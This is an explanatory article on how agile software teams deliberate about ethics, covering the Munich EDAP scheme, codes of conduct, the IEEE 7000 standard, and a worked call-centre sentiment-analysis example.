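# Ethical Deliberation in Agile Software Development: How Teams Make Software Meet Legal, Cultural and Moral Norms

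## What ethical deliberation in software development means

Ethical deliberation in software development means weighing the reasons for and against a design choice while a team is still building the product, and reaching a decision that the team can justify to other people. For example, a robot that helps to care for elderly patients might use video to interact with them. Its specification doesn't determine whether the robot should keep the recordings, keep them only in a form that protects the patient, or work without needing to store them, so a programmer will decide this by writing the code.

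The robot example comes from Gogoll, Zuber and colleagues' *Ethics in the Software Development Process* (2020). They belong to a Munich group of philosophers and software engineers who also devised EDAP (Ethical Deliberation for Agile Processes), a list of questions in eight phases for development teams. They place the storage question at the last of four levels of decisions. Society decides whether robots should look after the elderly at all. A company decides whether to build such a robot and how to earn money with it, and a project team decides what it can do, for instance whether it assists human carers or works alone. The developers decide how to implement each feature only after these decisions have been made.

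By the time work reaches the development team, other people have settled most questions, but never all of them. Gogoll and colleagues imagine a team that must keep birds off a property. It could mount spikes, bring in a falcon, play high-pitched noise, or catch the birds and release them elsewhere. The team does not decide whether the birds' movement should be restricted, but it does choose the method, and the methods affect the birds quite differently. Gogoll and colleagues call their ladder a stark simplification, which seems right, since a discovery at the bottom can reopen a question further up. For example, if the robot turns out to be useless without stored video, the company may have to reconsider. They also say that a developer who suspects management has overlooked a serious moral problem has a duty to ask about it.

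### Values, norms and reasons

A value is something people consider worth protecting or promoting, such as privacy or fairness, but it does not specify how to do so. A norm is a legal, social or moral rule about what someone must, may or must not do. In *Empowered and Embedded*, Zuber, Kacianka and colleagues (2021) show how a value leads to norms, using care as an example. The principle "do no harm to others" expresses care. Lawmakers can turn this principle into a legal right, and as a moral norm it forbids physical or psychological abuse. Each step adds something the value does not contain. For example, "delete the video when the call ends" does not follow from "privacy" by logic alone, so somebody has to supply the steps in between.

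What a value requires also depends on the setting. Gogoll and colleagues compare two uses of an app that tracks its user's location. Many people would accept constant tracking of professional athletes to combat doping, but would be appalled to find a navigation app doing the same to a driver going on holiday.

A normative reason is a consideration for or against doing something. Zuber, Kacianka and colleagues (2020) point out in *Ethische Deliberation für agile Softwareprozesse* ("Ethical deliberation for agile software processes") that economic facts, laws and social rules can all supply such reasons. Moral reasons are those whose force goes beyond the interests of the person acting. Suppose that stored video would make the care robot cheaper to improve, but some of the footage shows patients undressed. The company then has an economic reason to keep the recordings and a moral reason not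 to. A conflict of reasons is a moral conflict above all when one option would infringe on other people's freedoms or rights.

Most choices need no deliberation. People follow traffic rules and rules of politeness without thinking, and they are usually right to do so. Deliberation is needed when reasons support incompatible choices. According to the 2020 working paper, more information does not necessarily end it. For example, a team might know exactly how many patients object to being filmed and still have to decide how much weight to give their objections against better care.

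Philosophers have three main families of theory about how to decide:

- Consequentialism judges an action by its outcomes.
- Deontology holds that some duties and rights bind us even when breaking them would produce a better outcome.
- Virtue ethics asks what a person of good character would do, and which traits of character a practice encourages.

The Munich group turns each of these ethical theories into questions without adopting any of them outright. Would we want this feature in every similar situation? Do the benefits outweigh the costs, given how little we know about the future? Which attitudes does the software promote in its users, and which does it undermine? Gogoll and colleagues defend combining the theories because, in everyday life, people rarely judge all their options only by consequences or only by whether a choice would be right for everyone.

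The mixture can produce conflicting answers, and the group has no formula for ranking them, so two careful teams may reach opposite decisions about the same feature. The working paper accepts this and leaves the decision with the development team, but requires the team to state its reasons openly enough for third parties to follow and check them.

### Embedded values

An embedded value is one that a product's design promotes or harms, whether or not its makers intended it. This idea contradicts an older view that technology is neutral and only its users do good or harm. Zuber and colleagues trace the idea of embedded values to work in the late 1990s by Batya Friedman, a researcher in information systems, and the philosophers Helen Nissenbaum and Philip Brey.

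Friedman had by then begun to develop a method for acting on it. With Peter Kahn at the University of Washington she created value sensitive design, an approach that makes human values part of the design work from the start. Designers first list the people whom a technology touches, and the list includes people who never use it. The patient is a direct stakeholder in the care robot; a daughter who visits and walks past the camera is an indirect one. The designers then go back and forth between three kinds of inquiry:

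- A conceptual inquiry works out which values are at stake for whom, and where they clash.
- An empirical inquiry studies what those people in fact want and do.
- A technical inquiry examines how particular features support or obstruct the values.

The philosopher Noëmi Manders-Huits objected that value sensitive design traditionally defines a value as roughly whatever people consider important in life, which lets mere preferences count as moral values. Friedman and her co-author David Hendry have since said that the approach is committed at least to human well-being, justice and dignity. Zuber and colleagues, the Munich group, grant that value sensitive design has the best theoretical foundation of the methods in its family, but they regard all of these methods as secondary aids to a decision. The methods help a team carry values into a product once the team has identified and ranked them,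 but they barely address the working conditions in which anyone could do so.

Some harms involving software are side effects of a business model rather than the result of values embedded in the software. bidt, the Bavarian research institute that housed the group, contrasts face recognition with the rental platform Airbnb. A face recognition system with skewed results fails a moral requirement that everybody already knows. The developers can correct the data or the analysis, so they are clearly responsible. Airbnb's effect on local rents is a side effect of its business model. Developers could limit the number of flats on offer per square kilometre, but bidt thinks that this would go beyond their duty and that the problem belongs to society as a whole. The difference between the two cases has to do with who has the authority to decide rather than with technical difficulty, since a cap on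 listings is probably easier to program than a fair face recognition system.

### Why software is said to differ from older tools

Software reaches its users with many decisions already built in, whereas someone who buys a hammer decides more or less freely what to do with it. A search engine, for example, comes with criteria for which results belong at the top, and the person searching can change them only a little, if at all. Zuber and colleagues conclude that the technology itself partly determines how people can deal with it, and so restricts their autonomy.

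Users often cannot see how software influences them. Philosophers of technology call this opacity, because the influence of information technology is harder to notice and trace than that of a door or a hair dryer. A software engineer's decision directly becomes a technical requirement, which can be repeated in millions of copies of the product. Software is also now used in activities that people used to do without tools, such as keeping up friendships, sorting job applications and advising on parole.

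Presetting seems to distinguish software from other products only by degree. The paper's own list of preset products begins with the washing machine, whose makers have made assumptions about how much water and power it will use, and the paper concedes that every technology requires certain behaviour of its users. The stronger case for treating software differently rests on its scale and its malleability, which bidt also lists as a property of software. A company can alter a program after millions of people have begun to use it, and can do so for all of them at once. This makes a careless decision more dangerous than a badly shaped handle, but also easier to correct. Software makers therefore have a reason to deliberate repeatedly during a product's life, while the maker of a hammer might reasonably do it once.

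### What the Munich group means by an ethical machine

In their working paper, Zuber and colleagues define an "ethical machine" as a machine or software system that meets legal, cultural and moral standards because its developers reflected on the evaluations that go into its design, intended them and built them in. The machine carries out the developers' evaluations. The definition expressly excludes systems whose makers add a moral rule or variable to an algorithm to imitate human deliberation. Zuber and colleagues consider such imitation undesirable and far beyond the current state of research.

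The group compares software to an automatic door, which needs no feeling for safety because engineers make it safe by ensuring that it cannot crush anybody's arm. The group considers two of the types of system in the philosopher James Moor's classification, those that merely have moral effects and those whose design already contains moral attitudes. It leaves aside machines meant to work out and justify moral decisions themselves.

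The definition sets one condition on the product and another on how it was developed, and a product can meet one without meeting the other. A team may deliberate carefully and still ship software that breaks data protection law. If a team never discusses ethics but meets every standard by luck, its product would not qualify under the working paper's wording, although users would be no worse off for the lack of deliberation. A record of good deliberation therefore cannot replace a check of the finished system, and the EDAP scheme ends with such a check. The definition also includes no rule for resolving conflicts between legal, cultural and moral standards, which arise whenever a law permits something that many people find degrading, so teams have to address them through deliberation.

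### Scrum

The "agile" in the scheme's name refers to building software in short cycles, with requirements that can change after each one. Kent Beck and other experienced developers wrote the agile manifesto in 2001. Among other things, it favours "responding to change over following a plan". Scrum is the most common agile method. Zuber and colleagues cite a 2020 industry survey in which 95 percent of respondents said their organisations used agile development, but they suspect that some of these organisations had adopted only parts of it. Agile methods suit small teams whose requirements keep changing, such as those that make websites and phone apps. They are less suitable where regulators demand fixed processes and extensive documentation, as with braking systems.

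*The Scrum Guide* (Schwaber and Sutherland, 2020), a thirteen-page document by Scrum's two creators, sets out the rules. A Scrum team usually has ten members or fewer. The product owner speaks for customers and other stakeholders and keeps the product backlog, an ordered list of everything the product still needs. The scrum master coaches the team in the method and removes obstacles. All the other members are called developers, whatever their speciality. The team works in sprints, which have a fixed length of at most one month, often two weeks. Each sprint should produce a usable piece of software, called the increment, and is organised around four meetings.

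| Meeting | Time limit | What the team does |
|---|---|---|
| Sprint planning | 8 hours for a one-month sprint | Agrees on a goal, selects backlog items and plans the work |
| Daily scrum | 15 minutes | Developers check progress and adjust the plan for the next day |
| Sprint review | 4 hours for a one-month sprint | Shows the result to stakeholders and discusses what to do next |
| Sprint retrospective | 3 hours for a one-month sprint | Examines its own way of working and picks improvements |

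The definition of done is a written description of the quality that any increment must have. If an item falls short of it, the team may not release the item or even present it at the review, and returns it to the backlog. If a company has set a general definition of done, every team must treat it as a minimum.

Scrum's most important rule for ethics is perhaps that developers alone decide how to turn a backlog item into working software. They would therefore have to settle the question about the care robot's recordings unless a backlog item had already settled it. The Scrum Guide often refers to value, meaning the product's worth to its stakeholders. It also lists five "Scrum values" (commitment, focus, openness, respect and courage), which concern how team members work and treat one another. Neither sense of value covers a visitor whom the robot films, unless somebody counts her as a stakeholder.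 Zuber and colleagues find the same gap in the 2001 manifesto, which includes welcoming customers' changing requirements among its principles but does not explicitly mention the public interest.

### The EDAP project

bidt, in full the Bavarian Research Institute for Digital Transformation, belongs to the Bavarian Academy of Sciences. Its project on ethics in agile software development had two leaders, the philosopher Julian Nida-Rümelin of Ludwig Maximilian University and the software engineer Alexander Pretschner of the Technical University of Munich. With them worked the philosopher Niina Zuber, the behavioural economist Jan Gogoll and the computer scientist Severin Kacianka.

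The working paper of 23 June 2020 made the scheme public in a version named "EDAP-Schema 2019". Its authors were already trying it out in practice. They assumed that deliberating together would itself lead people to handle software more responsibly, and they announced a study to test this. On 21 April 2021, Gogoll and colleagues published their criticism of codes of conduct, the lists of values that professional bodies and companies issue, in *Philosophy & Technology*. The argument that agile methods are well suited to ethics followed in 2022, in *Humanities and Social Sciences Communications*. In May of that year, Zuber defended a doctoral thesis on the subject, *Ethik in der Softwareentwicklung* ("Ethics in software development"), with the two project leaders as examiners.

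By the time the project ended on 31 December 2025, the group described its approach more simply than it had in 2020. The closing account on bidt's project page, *Ethics in agile software development (EDAP)*, describes three stages: identify what is ethically relevant, weigh the values and conflicts, and embed the solution in the software and in the process that produces it. It also emphasises the employer's role more, because the goodwill of individual developers achieves little without time, clear responsibilities and opportunities to talk. Gogoll and Zuber (2026) collect the results in *Introduction to Ethical Software Development*, a free 134-page book, and devote the last of its eight chapters to organisations.

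In an interview bidt published to mark the end of the project, Gogoll discussed AI assistants that write code faster than people do, a development the 2020 scheme did not account for. Gogoll expects developers to write less code themselves and spend more of their time examining and selecting what the assistants produce, and argues that this increases their ethical responsibility.

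## What codes of conduct and the IEEE 7000 standard settle, and what they leave open

A code of conduct is probably the first written guidance on ethics that a software developer encounters. The Association for Computing Machinery (ACM), a professional body, adopted its first code in 1972 and revised its code in 2018 for the first time in 26 years. The Munich group counted more than a hundred codes for software development that professional associations, companies, campaign groups and scientists produced in about ten years.

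The codes largely agree on broad principles but less on the details. Gogoll and colleagues draw on several surveys of codes for artificial intelligence, all published by 2020. Anna Jobin and colleagues found eleven recurring principles in 84 such documents, ranging from transparency, in 73 of them, to solidarity, in 6. Jessica Fjeld and colleagues sorted eight principles under privacy, including consent, a right to erasure and a right to have errors corrected. Yi Zeng and colleagues found that privacy comes up most often in governments' codes, less often in academic ones and least often in companies'.

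### Why a code cannot choose a design

Gogoll and colleagues accept the values in the codes, such as human dignity, which hardly anyone could reasonably reject. But they argue that these values don't specify a design. What a value requires depends on the setting, so the people who write a code cannot work out in advance what privacy or safety will require of each product. Most codes also list many values without ranking them, and in practice the values conflict. The code therefore "underdetermines" the design, meaning that several incompatible designs are consistent with it.

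Suppose the care robot calls an ambulance one night for a patient who turns out to be fine, and her daughter asks why. The team could have designed the robot to keep the full video of the minutes before the call, a blurred version, a single line of text ("fall detected, 3:12"), or nothing. With each step down this list, the patient gains privacy and the daughter learns less. The team can discard some designs without any moral argument. For example, if the robot stored the full video without marking the moment that set off the alarm, the daughter would learn less than she would with the mark, and the patient would have no more privacy. Among the designs that remain, which economists call Pareto optimal, the team can gain privacy only by giving up transparency, and vice versa. A code that lists both values can't help the team choose among these designs, since someone could defend each of them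 by citing either privacy or transparency.

Gogoll and colleagues expect developers in this position to react in four ways:

- *Cherry-picking.* Developers choose the value that is cheapest to implement or that supports what they already wanted to do. A team with plenty of storage might keep all the video and call it transparency.
- *Indifference.* Developers stop taking the code seriously, because its values are obvious and could justify contradictory choices.
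- *After-the-fact justification.* Developers build the product first and then look for values that it happens to satisfy. Until then, the values have little influence on their work.
- *Gut feeling.* Developers fall back on intuition. This is risky with new technology, because a rule of thumb that worked in earlier cases may not suit an unfamiliar one.

The paper supports these predictions with general research on motivated reasoning and mental shortcuts, but reports no observations of developers using codes. A team could also talk itself into the cheapest option during a meeting, though somebody there might object.

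The ACM code is consistent with much of the argument. It says that it "is not an algorithm for solving ethical problems" but a basis for ethical decisions. Gogoll and colleagues reply that the real basis is then the developer's own deliberation, and that codes become "rather useless" once legitimate values conflict. "Rather useless" seems too strong. A code can't tell the team how much weight to give the patient's privacy, but it can remind a team that has thought only about the daughter's question to weigh privacy too. The argument shows that codes are insufficient, which is enough for the Munich group's purposes.

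### Does reading a code change decisions?

McNamara, Smith and Murphy-Hill (2018), in *Does ACM’s Code of Ethics Change Ethical Decision Making in Software Development?*, tested the ACM code's effect on the decisions of 63 students from a third-year software engineering course and 105 professional developers in the United States with at least five years' experience. Participants imagined they had just joined a fictional company as lead developer. About half read that the company's culture was based on strong ethical standards. The others read that it was based on the ACM code, saw a short version of the code and could open the full text. All participants then read eleven short scenarios in random order and chose one of two actions, or "unsure", for each. Seven scenarios came from questions programmers had posted on Stack Exchange, and four came from an earlier study of business students.

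The code made no statistically significant difference in any of the eleven scenarios, for students or professionals. In one scenario, a developer could either download data to a personal hard drive and continue working at home, or stay longer at the office. Among professionals, 84 percent chose to stay, both in the group that had seen the code (41 of 49) and in the group that had not (47 of 56). Excluding two students who had apparently not spent time on the code did not change the overall result.

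The experiment measured what people said they would do, and its groups were small enough that it could have missed a modest effect. The comparison group had also just read about strong ethical standards, so the experiment measured what the code adds to a general reminder about ethics, which may be less than what it adds without one. Results from other fields are mixed. McNamara and colleagues cite six studies in which people made fewer unethical choices when a code was present, and two that found no significant effect. A single reading of the ACM code probably does little, but the experiment did not test the effect of years of training with it.

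A side result led McNamara and colleagues to suggest that developers might decide better if they could see how their own task resembles a notorious case. One scenario resembled the Volkswagen emissions scandal, in which software made diesel cars run more cleanly whenever regulators were testing them. Nineteen students mentioned the scandal afterwards, and none was willing to write such software. Students who did not mention it were more willing (p = 0.013). The comparison was not randomized, however, and students who follow such news may differ in other ways.

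Codes have other uses that the experiment did not test. McNamara and colleagues list several from earlier research: a code makes managers clarify what they consider ethical, lets employees think about problems before they arise, helps with training, and gives an employee a reason to refuse an unethical task. The last use may matter most. Engineers at Volkswagen raised objections with their managers but did not go to the authorities, and a developer who can point to a published rule is in a stronger position than one who can only report feeling uneasy. Members of a profession can also use a code as a shared standard for judging one another's conduct. Emerson Murphy-Hill, one of the experimenters, told NC State (2018), the university where the study took place, that maintaining a robust code was still "an admirable thing for ACM to do". The Munich group uses codes as a source of values for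 a team to consider at the start.

### From a list of values to a process

The main alternative to a code, the IEEE 7000 standard, grew out of a similar complaint. Sarah Spiekermann, an information systems researcher at the Vienna University of Economics and Business, argues that lists of values overlook what is ethically relevant. She was vice-chair of the working group that spent about five years writing the standard for the IEEE, an engineering association, which approved it in June 2021. In November 2022 the international standards bodies ISO and IEC adopted it as ISO/IEC/IEEE 24748-7000, part of *Systems and software engineering* (2022). Its use is voluntary. It describes how an organisation can find, rank and record values while designing a system, but gives no specific guidance on designing algorithms that are fair or protect privacy.

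In *Value-based Engineering with IEEE 7000*, Spiekermann and Winkler (2022) argue against starting with a list of values. Students in Vienna analysed a system that would track shoppers inside a fashion store with many older customers. One group had read a list of values that included privacy, and named privacy as the most important issue. Another group had not read the list but had visited the store and talked to customers. They found that these customers most wanted help from staff, and cared less about privacy if sharing their location brought them help. Spiekermann and Winkler conclude that lists can bias a team. However, only the second group had visited the store, which could explain the result as well as the list does.

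### How the IEEE 7000 process works

Spiekermann and Winkler had already described the method in detail in *Value-based Engineering for Ethics by Design* (2020), using a telemedicine start-up as their main case. The start-up wanted general practitioners to talk to patients by video and then refer them to specialists whom other doctors had rated highly.

An organisation begins by writing a rough account of what the system will do, where data will flow and which outside services it will need. The start-up planned to use another company's video software and to store health data in a remote cloud. Spiekermann and Winkler hold the start-up responsible for these partners too, because patients would lose trust in it if the cloud provider leaked their records. They admit that a company with a budget for five people may have little control over such a provider.

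The organisation then lists its direct and indirect stakeholders, as in value sensitive design, and invites critics to take part. The start-up's list had 20 entries, including students who might want a sick note on the day of an exam, elderly people without internet access, and young doctors whose reputations were not yet good enough for a high rating.

Representatives of these groups answer three questions, one from each of the main families of ethical theory. What good and bad effects would the system have if many people used it? How would it affect people's character in the long run? Which of the values at stake do the representatives consider so important that society must preserve them? If the culture where the system will operate has its own ethical tradition, the organisation adds a fourth question based on that tradition.

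The start-up's business plan listed 12 values, such as efficiency and convenience. The three questions produced 467 possible effects, 253 of them good and 214 bad. The question about consequences produced the most ideas, while the question about character produced the most original ones. For example, doctors who rate one another might become competitive and dishonest.

Someone then has to sort this material into clusters. At the start-up, grouping the 467 effects into 14 clusters took several days. Each cluster has a "core value", such as privacy, and several "value qualities", the specific forms that the value takes in this product. For patients' privacy, these included control over their health data, security and anonymity. The organisation then checks each cluster against the law and the philosophical literature, because stakeholders rarely think of everything. European data protection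 law, for instance, adds a right to move one's data to another provider.

Executives and stakeholder representatives rank the clusters using seven criteria, including whether stakeholders agree that the system is good for society, whether the organisation treats people merely as a means, and whether its leaders can personally accept responsibility for the order they have chosen. Existing ethical guidelines are another criterion, so they also check the ranking against the codes. In the fashion store, data protection law would move privacy back up the ranking, even if customers had put it below help from staff.

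Ranking core values decides in practice which one gives way first, although Spiekermann and Winkler write that the method does not treat these values as trade-offs. They advised the start-up to put knowledge first and build a secure platform where doctors could help one another with difficult cases. But the chief executive put equality first and chose a lean help desk that would refer any patient, insured or not, while storing as little data as possible. The same 14 clusters led to two quite different products, so the process did not remove the underdetermination that Gogoll and colleagues find in codes. Its advantage is that identifiable executives have to make the choice openly and sign it. They may also conclude that they should not build the system at all.

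In the next step, the team turns each value quality into an "ethical value requirement", if possible with a testable threshold. For informed consent, a quality of privacy, the requirement might be that users can easily give or refuse consent after reading information that a layperson understands. Some requirements need no programming. For example, a shop that offers a help button has to employ enough staff to answer requests.

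For technical requirements, the team identifies what could prevent the system from meeting them and designs a control against each threat. One threat to informed consent is a long legal text that users accept without understanding, and a control might be a short summary tested on laypeople. Where health, security or another critical value is at stake, the team also estimates how likely each threat is and how much damage it could do, and records the risk that remains. A numbered "value register" links every control to its requirement, value quality and core value, so an auditor can see why a feature exists and who approved it.

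### Uses and certification

Most of the published results come from people who helped to develop the method. The chief technology officer of Yoma, a UNICEF platform, would use it again and told Spiekermann that it would bring an "80–85% change in terms of how you design a system". Spiekermann and Winkler report that teams in three case studies detected ten times more potential harms than with ordinary development. This is evidence that the method's questions help teams think of possible harms, but not that the finished product causes fewer of them.

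Public bodies have nevertheless taken an interest in value-based engineering. In July 2024 Austrian Standards, the national standards body, began to certify individuals as "ambassadors" for the method. In October 2024 the City of Vienna announced that it would use the method to improve its web portal, mein.wien, and aimed for at least one certification against the standard. A 2025 white paper from the European Defence Agency recommends the method for designing defence systems.

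Certifying a system is harder than certifying that a person knows the method, because people disagree about whether a product has realised a value such as transparency, and some users won't notice the value at all. Spiekermann and Winkler acknowledged this problem in 2020 and proposed measuring an organisation's "ethical maturity" by how many core value clusters its design addresses. That measures the organisation's effort, so Vienna could score well for a portal that its residents still find opaque.

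### Before the code or during it?

The Munich group's main objection is that the standard, as the group reads it, does not consider agile development and implies that a team can identify all ethical issues before it writes any software. The group thinks that many issues appear only when a team has to make a concrete technical decision, and that planning everything in advance usually slows development. For example, the care robot's developers might add a ready-made crash-reporting tool and then discover that it sends the last few camera images to the tool's supplier, a problem that a stakeholder workshop held a year earlier would not have found.

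The standard's text only partly supports this reading. It concentrates on the stages before and during design, but ISO/IEC/IEEE describe it as relevant to organisations of every size and type "using their own life cycle models", which does not exclude Scrum. The same series now includes a part on agility in systems engineering, ISO/IEC/IEEE's *Systems and software engineering* (2026).

Spiekermann and Winkler addressed this question in 2020, before the Munich group raised its objection. They grant that value-based engineering "requires some backpedaling" from agile habits, because it takes time to think about values and write documentation. But they write that only real use will reveal everything that is ethically relevant about a system, so the organisation should collect feedback after launch and add any new values to the process. For requirements that carry little risk, they consider the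 design work largely compatible with agile development.

They do insist on starting early, and the telemedicine case shows why. A year into the project, advisers warned the chief executive that ranking doctors could cause competition and distrust among them, but he or she did not want to listen. The start-up spent another year in talks with doctors' associations, which eventually declined to cooperate, and it gave up the ranking. This is only one case, told by the people who gave the advice. Still, a development team working in two-week sprints could hardly have corrected the problem, because the ranking was the start-up's main selling point.

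Much of the dispute therefore arises because the two sides are looking at different decisions. Spiekermann and Winkler focus mainly on what a product is for, which the Munich group leaves to management. The Munich group focuses on choices such as the crash-reporting tool, which developers can recognise only once development is well under way. An organisation could sensibly use both approaches, but the disagreement about effort would remain. Sorting 467 effects takes days, and a small company may reasonably doubt that it can spare the time.

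### The Value Lead

The standard creates a new role, the Value Lead, to guide an organisation through the process. This person needs to know moral philosophy, the details of values such as privacy, and enough engineering to connect them. The computer scientists Haas and Sessler (2022) propose their own method for Scrum teams in *Integration moralischer Anforderungen in den agilen Entwicklungsprozess KI-basierter Anwendungen* ("Integrating moral requirements into the agile development process of AI-based applications"). They doubt that small firms and start-ups could fill the post. According to the standard, the Value Lead is "not the person in charge of ethics", but Haas and Sessler fear that colleagues will hand ethics over to the Value Lead, and think that companies may put one person in charge of it in practice. They would rather make ethics part of the developers' ordinary discussions.

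Spiekermann and Winkler want everyone on the project, including managers, to take part. In their 2020 version, executives sign the ranking of values, and engineers sign for the level of risk they accept when they choose a control. These signatures make it harder for anyone to claim later that ethics was somebody else's job. The paper would also give the expert's role to a permanent member of the team, possibly the scrum master or product manager, and it gives the expert a great deal of influence. The expert decides which values count as "core" and should trust their own judgement over a count of how often people mentioned each one, though they must then confirm the result with the stakeholders. Colleagues who see one person handling so much of the ethical work might well leave the rest to that person too.

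Gogoll and colleagues raise a similar objection to a proposal by Stuart McLennan and others to place an ethicist in every development team. They think it would cost too much and that too few ethicists understand software. Even where a company employs specialists, developers can end up making the decisions. Under the European "right to be forgotten", people can ask Google to remove certain search results about them. Gogoll and colleagues cite a report that, for at least some of these requests, a software engineer flagged the request as a bug and in effect made the final decision, without a last review by the legal team.

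## The eight phases of the EDAP scheme

Developers often end up making moral decisions anyway, so the Munich group wants them to do so methodically and record their reasons. In the 2020 working paper, Zuber and colleagues complain that teams usually settle design questions by intuition, and that the unstated moral views of a superior or a few persuasive speakers often prevail. They find existing worksheets, such as the Ethics Canvas, only partly helpful because these prompt a team to think about stakeholders, laws and side effects but don't help it rank values, resolve conflicts or fit the discussion into its normal work.

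EDAP therefore separates tasks that tend to get mixed together in a brainstorming session. The team records which values people hold, examines which of those values it should act on, and then translates the result into software. The scheme divides this work into eight phases.

| Phase | What the team starts with | What it should have at the end |
|---|---|---|
| I. Description of the system | The request and the existing product | A list of the people involved and of technical options |
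| II. Description of values | Human rights, codes of conduct, company statements, stakeholders' views | A list of values, not yet judged |
| III. Bias | The company's history and the limits of the technology | A list of ways the system could undermine those values |
| IV. Value conflicts | Values that pull in different directions | Options in order of preference, with reasons |
| V. Ethical theory | A conflict that phase IV did not resolve | Arguments for and against under three theories |
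| VI. Judgement | The results of phase IV and, if needed, phase V | A yes (go on to phase VII) or a no (back to phase II) |
| VII. Technical feasibility | A positive judgement | A design, and a list of demands it cannot meet |
| VIII. Verification | The system and the standards it should meet | Test cases and their results |

These numbers follow the working paper's tables. Its running text calls the step on ethical theory phase VI, and has most teams go straight from phase IV to phase VII. Most teams should probably skip only the ethical theory, because in the tables the judgement explicitly uses the results of phase IV. Taken literally, the running text would have them skip the judgement too. Zuber and colleagues also expect teams to move back and forth between phases, and to think about feasibility and testing from the beginning.

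### Phases I to III: the system, its values and its biases

Zuber and colleagues illustrate the scheme with a thought experiment about a call centre. The company already records its employees' calls for training, and its software handles routine measures such as call length and customer feedback. It now asks a development team to add sentiment analysis, which infers the feelings behind spoken words. The company hopes to improve its training, partly by having the software pick out aggressive calls in advance.

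In phase I the team describes the overall situation, lists everyone who influences the system or is affected by it, and collects technical ways of reaching the goal. The example includes customers, call-centre employees and the people responsible for training, but only one technical option, sentiment analysis. This is a weak start, because a team with one option can only accept or reject it. Without using software that interprets voices, employees could mark difficult calls themselves, or trainers could begin with the calls that received the worst feedback.

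In phase II the team gathers values without judging them. Some, such as human rights, are binding. Others come from professional codes, the company's mission statement and the stakeholders. The example has separate lines for the management, the trainers and the employees, but Zuber and colleagues leave all three blank. The team would learn the employees' views from the works council, which employees elect to represent them in German companies. As an illustration, the employees might want privacy and a fair assessment of their work, the management might want satisfied customers at a reasonable cost, and the trainers might want good material for their courses. Customers have no line, although the team listed them in phase I and the software would analyse their side of the conversation too.

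The team's choice of codes also shapes the list. According to bidt's overview of the field, *Ethics in software development*, the values in ethical frameworks sometimes seem arbitrary or poorly grounded in theory. It suggests digital humanism, a philosophy centred on people as authors of their own lives, as a firmer source. EDAP has no rule for choosing among codes, so a team could leave out an inconvenient one.

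The scheme does not include the basic question of whether the law permits the feature, an omission that would matter in the example today. CX Today's *Could Your Contact Center's Sentiment Tool Break EU Rules?* reports that a European ban on emotion recognition in workplaces took effect in February 2025. Vendors use the term "sentiment analysis" for quite different products, some of which detect only keywords, silences or interruptions. But the working paper's definition refers to feelings behind speech, which comes close to what the ban describes. A European team would therefore need legal advice before it weighed anything else, and the law might already have settled the decision. The rest of the example still shows how the scheme works, though not how a European company should decide today.

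In phase III the team looks for three kinds of bias that could undermine the values it has listed:

- *Pre-existing bias* comes from institutions, practices and attitudes. The call-centre company has always used all the data it legally could to measure its employees' performance as well, and there has been one case of illegal use.
- *Technical bias* comes from the limits of the technology. Sentiment analysis repeatedly misclassifies what people say.
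- *Emergent bias* arises once people use the system in real situations. Zuber and colleagues note only that it would show itself over time. Employees might, for instance, adopt a cheerful tone that the software rates highly, whether or not it helps the caller.

For technical bias, the working paper gives accuracy figures of 85.7 percent for people and up to 77.1 percent for machine learning, taken from a 2017 study by Zadeh and colleagues. The machine learning figure reflects the technology of that time, so a team today would have to test current software on its own calls.

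The old figures still show how much depends on how the software is used. Suppose that 50 of 1,000 calls are aggressive, and that the software is right 77.1 percent of the time about both aggressive and calm calls. It would flag about 39 aggressive calls and 218 calm ones. A trainer might be content with this, since listening to 257 calls takes much less time than listening to 1,000. But about 85 percent of the flagged calls would be false alarms, so a supervisor who treated a flag as a mark against an employee would usually be wrong. The company's habit of measuring performance makes it quite likely that supervisors would use the flags this way. A team that considered accuracy separately from the company's history would probably miss the problem.

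### Phases IV to VI: conflict, theory and judgement

In phase IV the team asks which of the stakeholders' values conflict. In the example, the works council objects by citing the employees' right to privacy, while the people responsible for training represent the company's interest in profit. This description already favours the works council, because it sets a right against money. The trainers could reply that better training also helps callers and the employees who deal with angry ones. The team should therefore check with each party that it has described their position fairly.

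A value can also conflict with itself. The working paper has a line for such conflicts but gives no example. Employees' well-being might be one. If the software found calls in which customers shouted at an employee, the company could offer that employee support, but the same recording would also show whether the employee shouted back.

The team then ranks its options by preference, using the facts it has gathered and giving its reasons. Zuber and colleagues call this "pre-theoretical" deliberation, because it requires no ethical theory. They offer two possible results for the call centre. In one, the team decides that the good of the company commissioning the work outweighs an unlikely misuse or bad consequences for the employees. In the other, the team doesn't want its name associated with a product that someone uses to violate human dignity.

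Both results have weaknesses that anyone could find by reading the earlier entries. The team that calls misuse "unlikely" recorded in phase III that the company had a past case of illegal data use. The team may still be right, perhaps because the company has changed its managers since then, but it would have to say why. The team that refuses cites its own reputation, which is self-interest rather than a moral reason in the group's sense. It should appeal to the dignity of the employees instead.

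A team needs phase V only if phase IV has produced no reasonable recommendation, although Zuber and colleagues also consider it useful for training. The team collects arguments under the three families of ethical theory. The working paper supplies one on each side for the call centre:

| Theory | For adding the analysis | Against adding it |
|---|---|---|
| Deontology | The customer is always king. | Privacy has absolute protection. |
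| Consequentialism | Small compromises are acceptable for the sake of the company's success. | A data protection scandal could do lasting damage to the company and to the developers' own reputations. |
| Virtue ethics and professional ethos | Developers should carry out a commission as well as they can. | Developers should not write software that others can misuse for surveillance. |

The working paper lists the deontological arguments the other way round, with privacy under "pro", presumably because privacy is an argument for the value rather than for the feature. A team that copied the table would need to watch for this, because "pro" in the other columns clearly means in favour of building the feature.

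These are sample entries, and some are open to objection. "The customer is always king" is a commercial slogan, and a deontologist would more likely appeal to the duty to keep a contract. If privacy had absolute protection, the company could hardly defend the recordings it already makes. Both consequentialist arguments cover only the effects on the company and the developers, but a consequentialist would also count those on employees and callers. A team with no training in philosophy could easily make similar mistakes, and the scheme doesn't include anyone to correct them.

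At the end of Phase V, the developers ask whether it is desirable for such a technology to become part of our lives at all. They might accept sentiment analysis in this call centre, where trainers use it carefully, and still not want to live in a world where every employer reads moods from voices. The working paper doesn't explain how much this wider concern should weigh against the interests of one client.

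In Phase VI, the judgement, the team asks whether it *should* think about building the feature, given the moral reasons, and whether it *wants* to, given the economic and other reasons. It also considers whether the stakeholders' benefits and burdens match, and whether the feature fits the company's stated principles. In the call centre, the company would gain most of the benefit and the employees would bear most of the risk, which counts against the feature unless the team can change how the benefit or the risk is shared. Zuber and colleagues don't say what their imaginary team decides.

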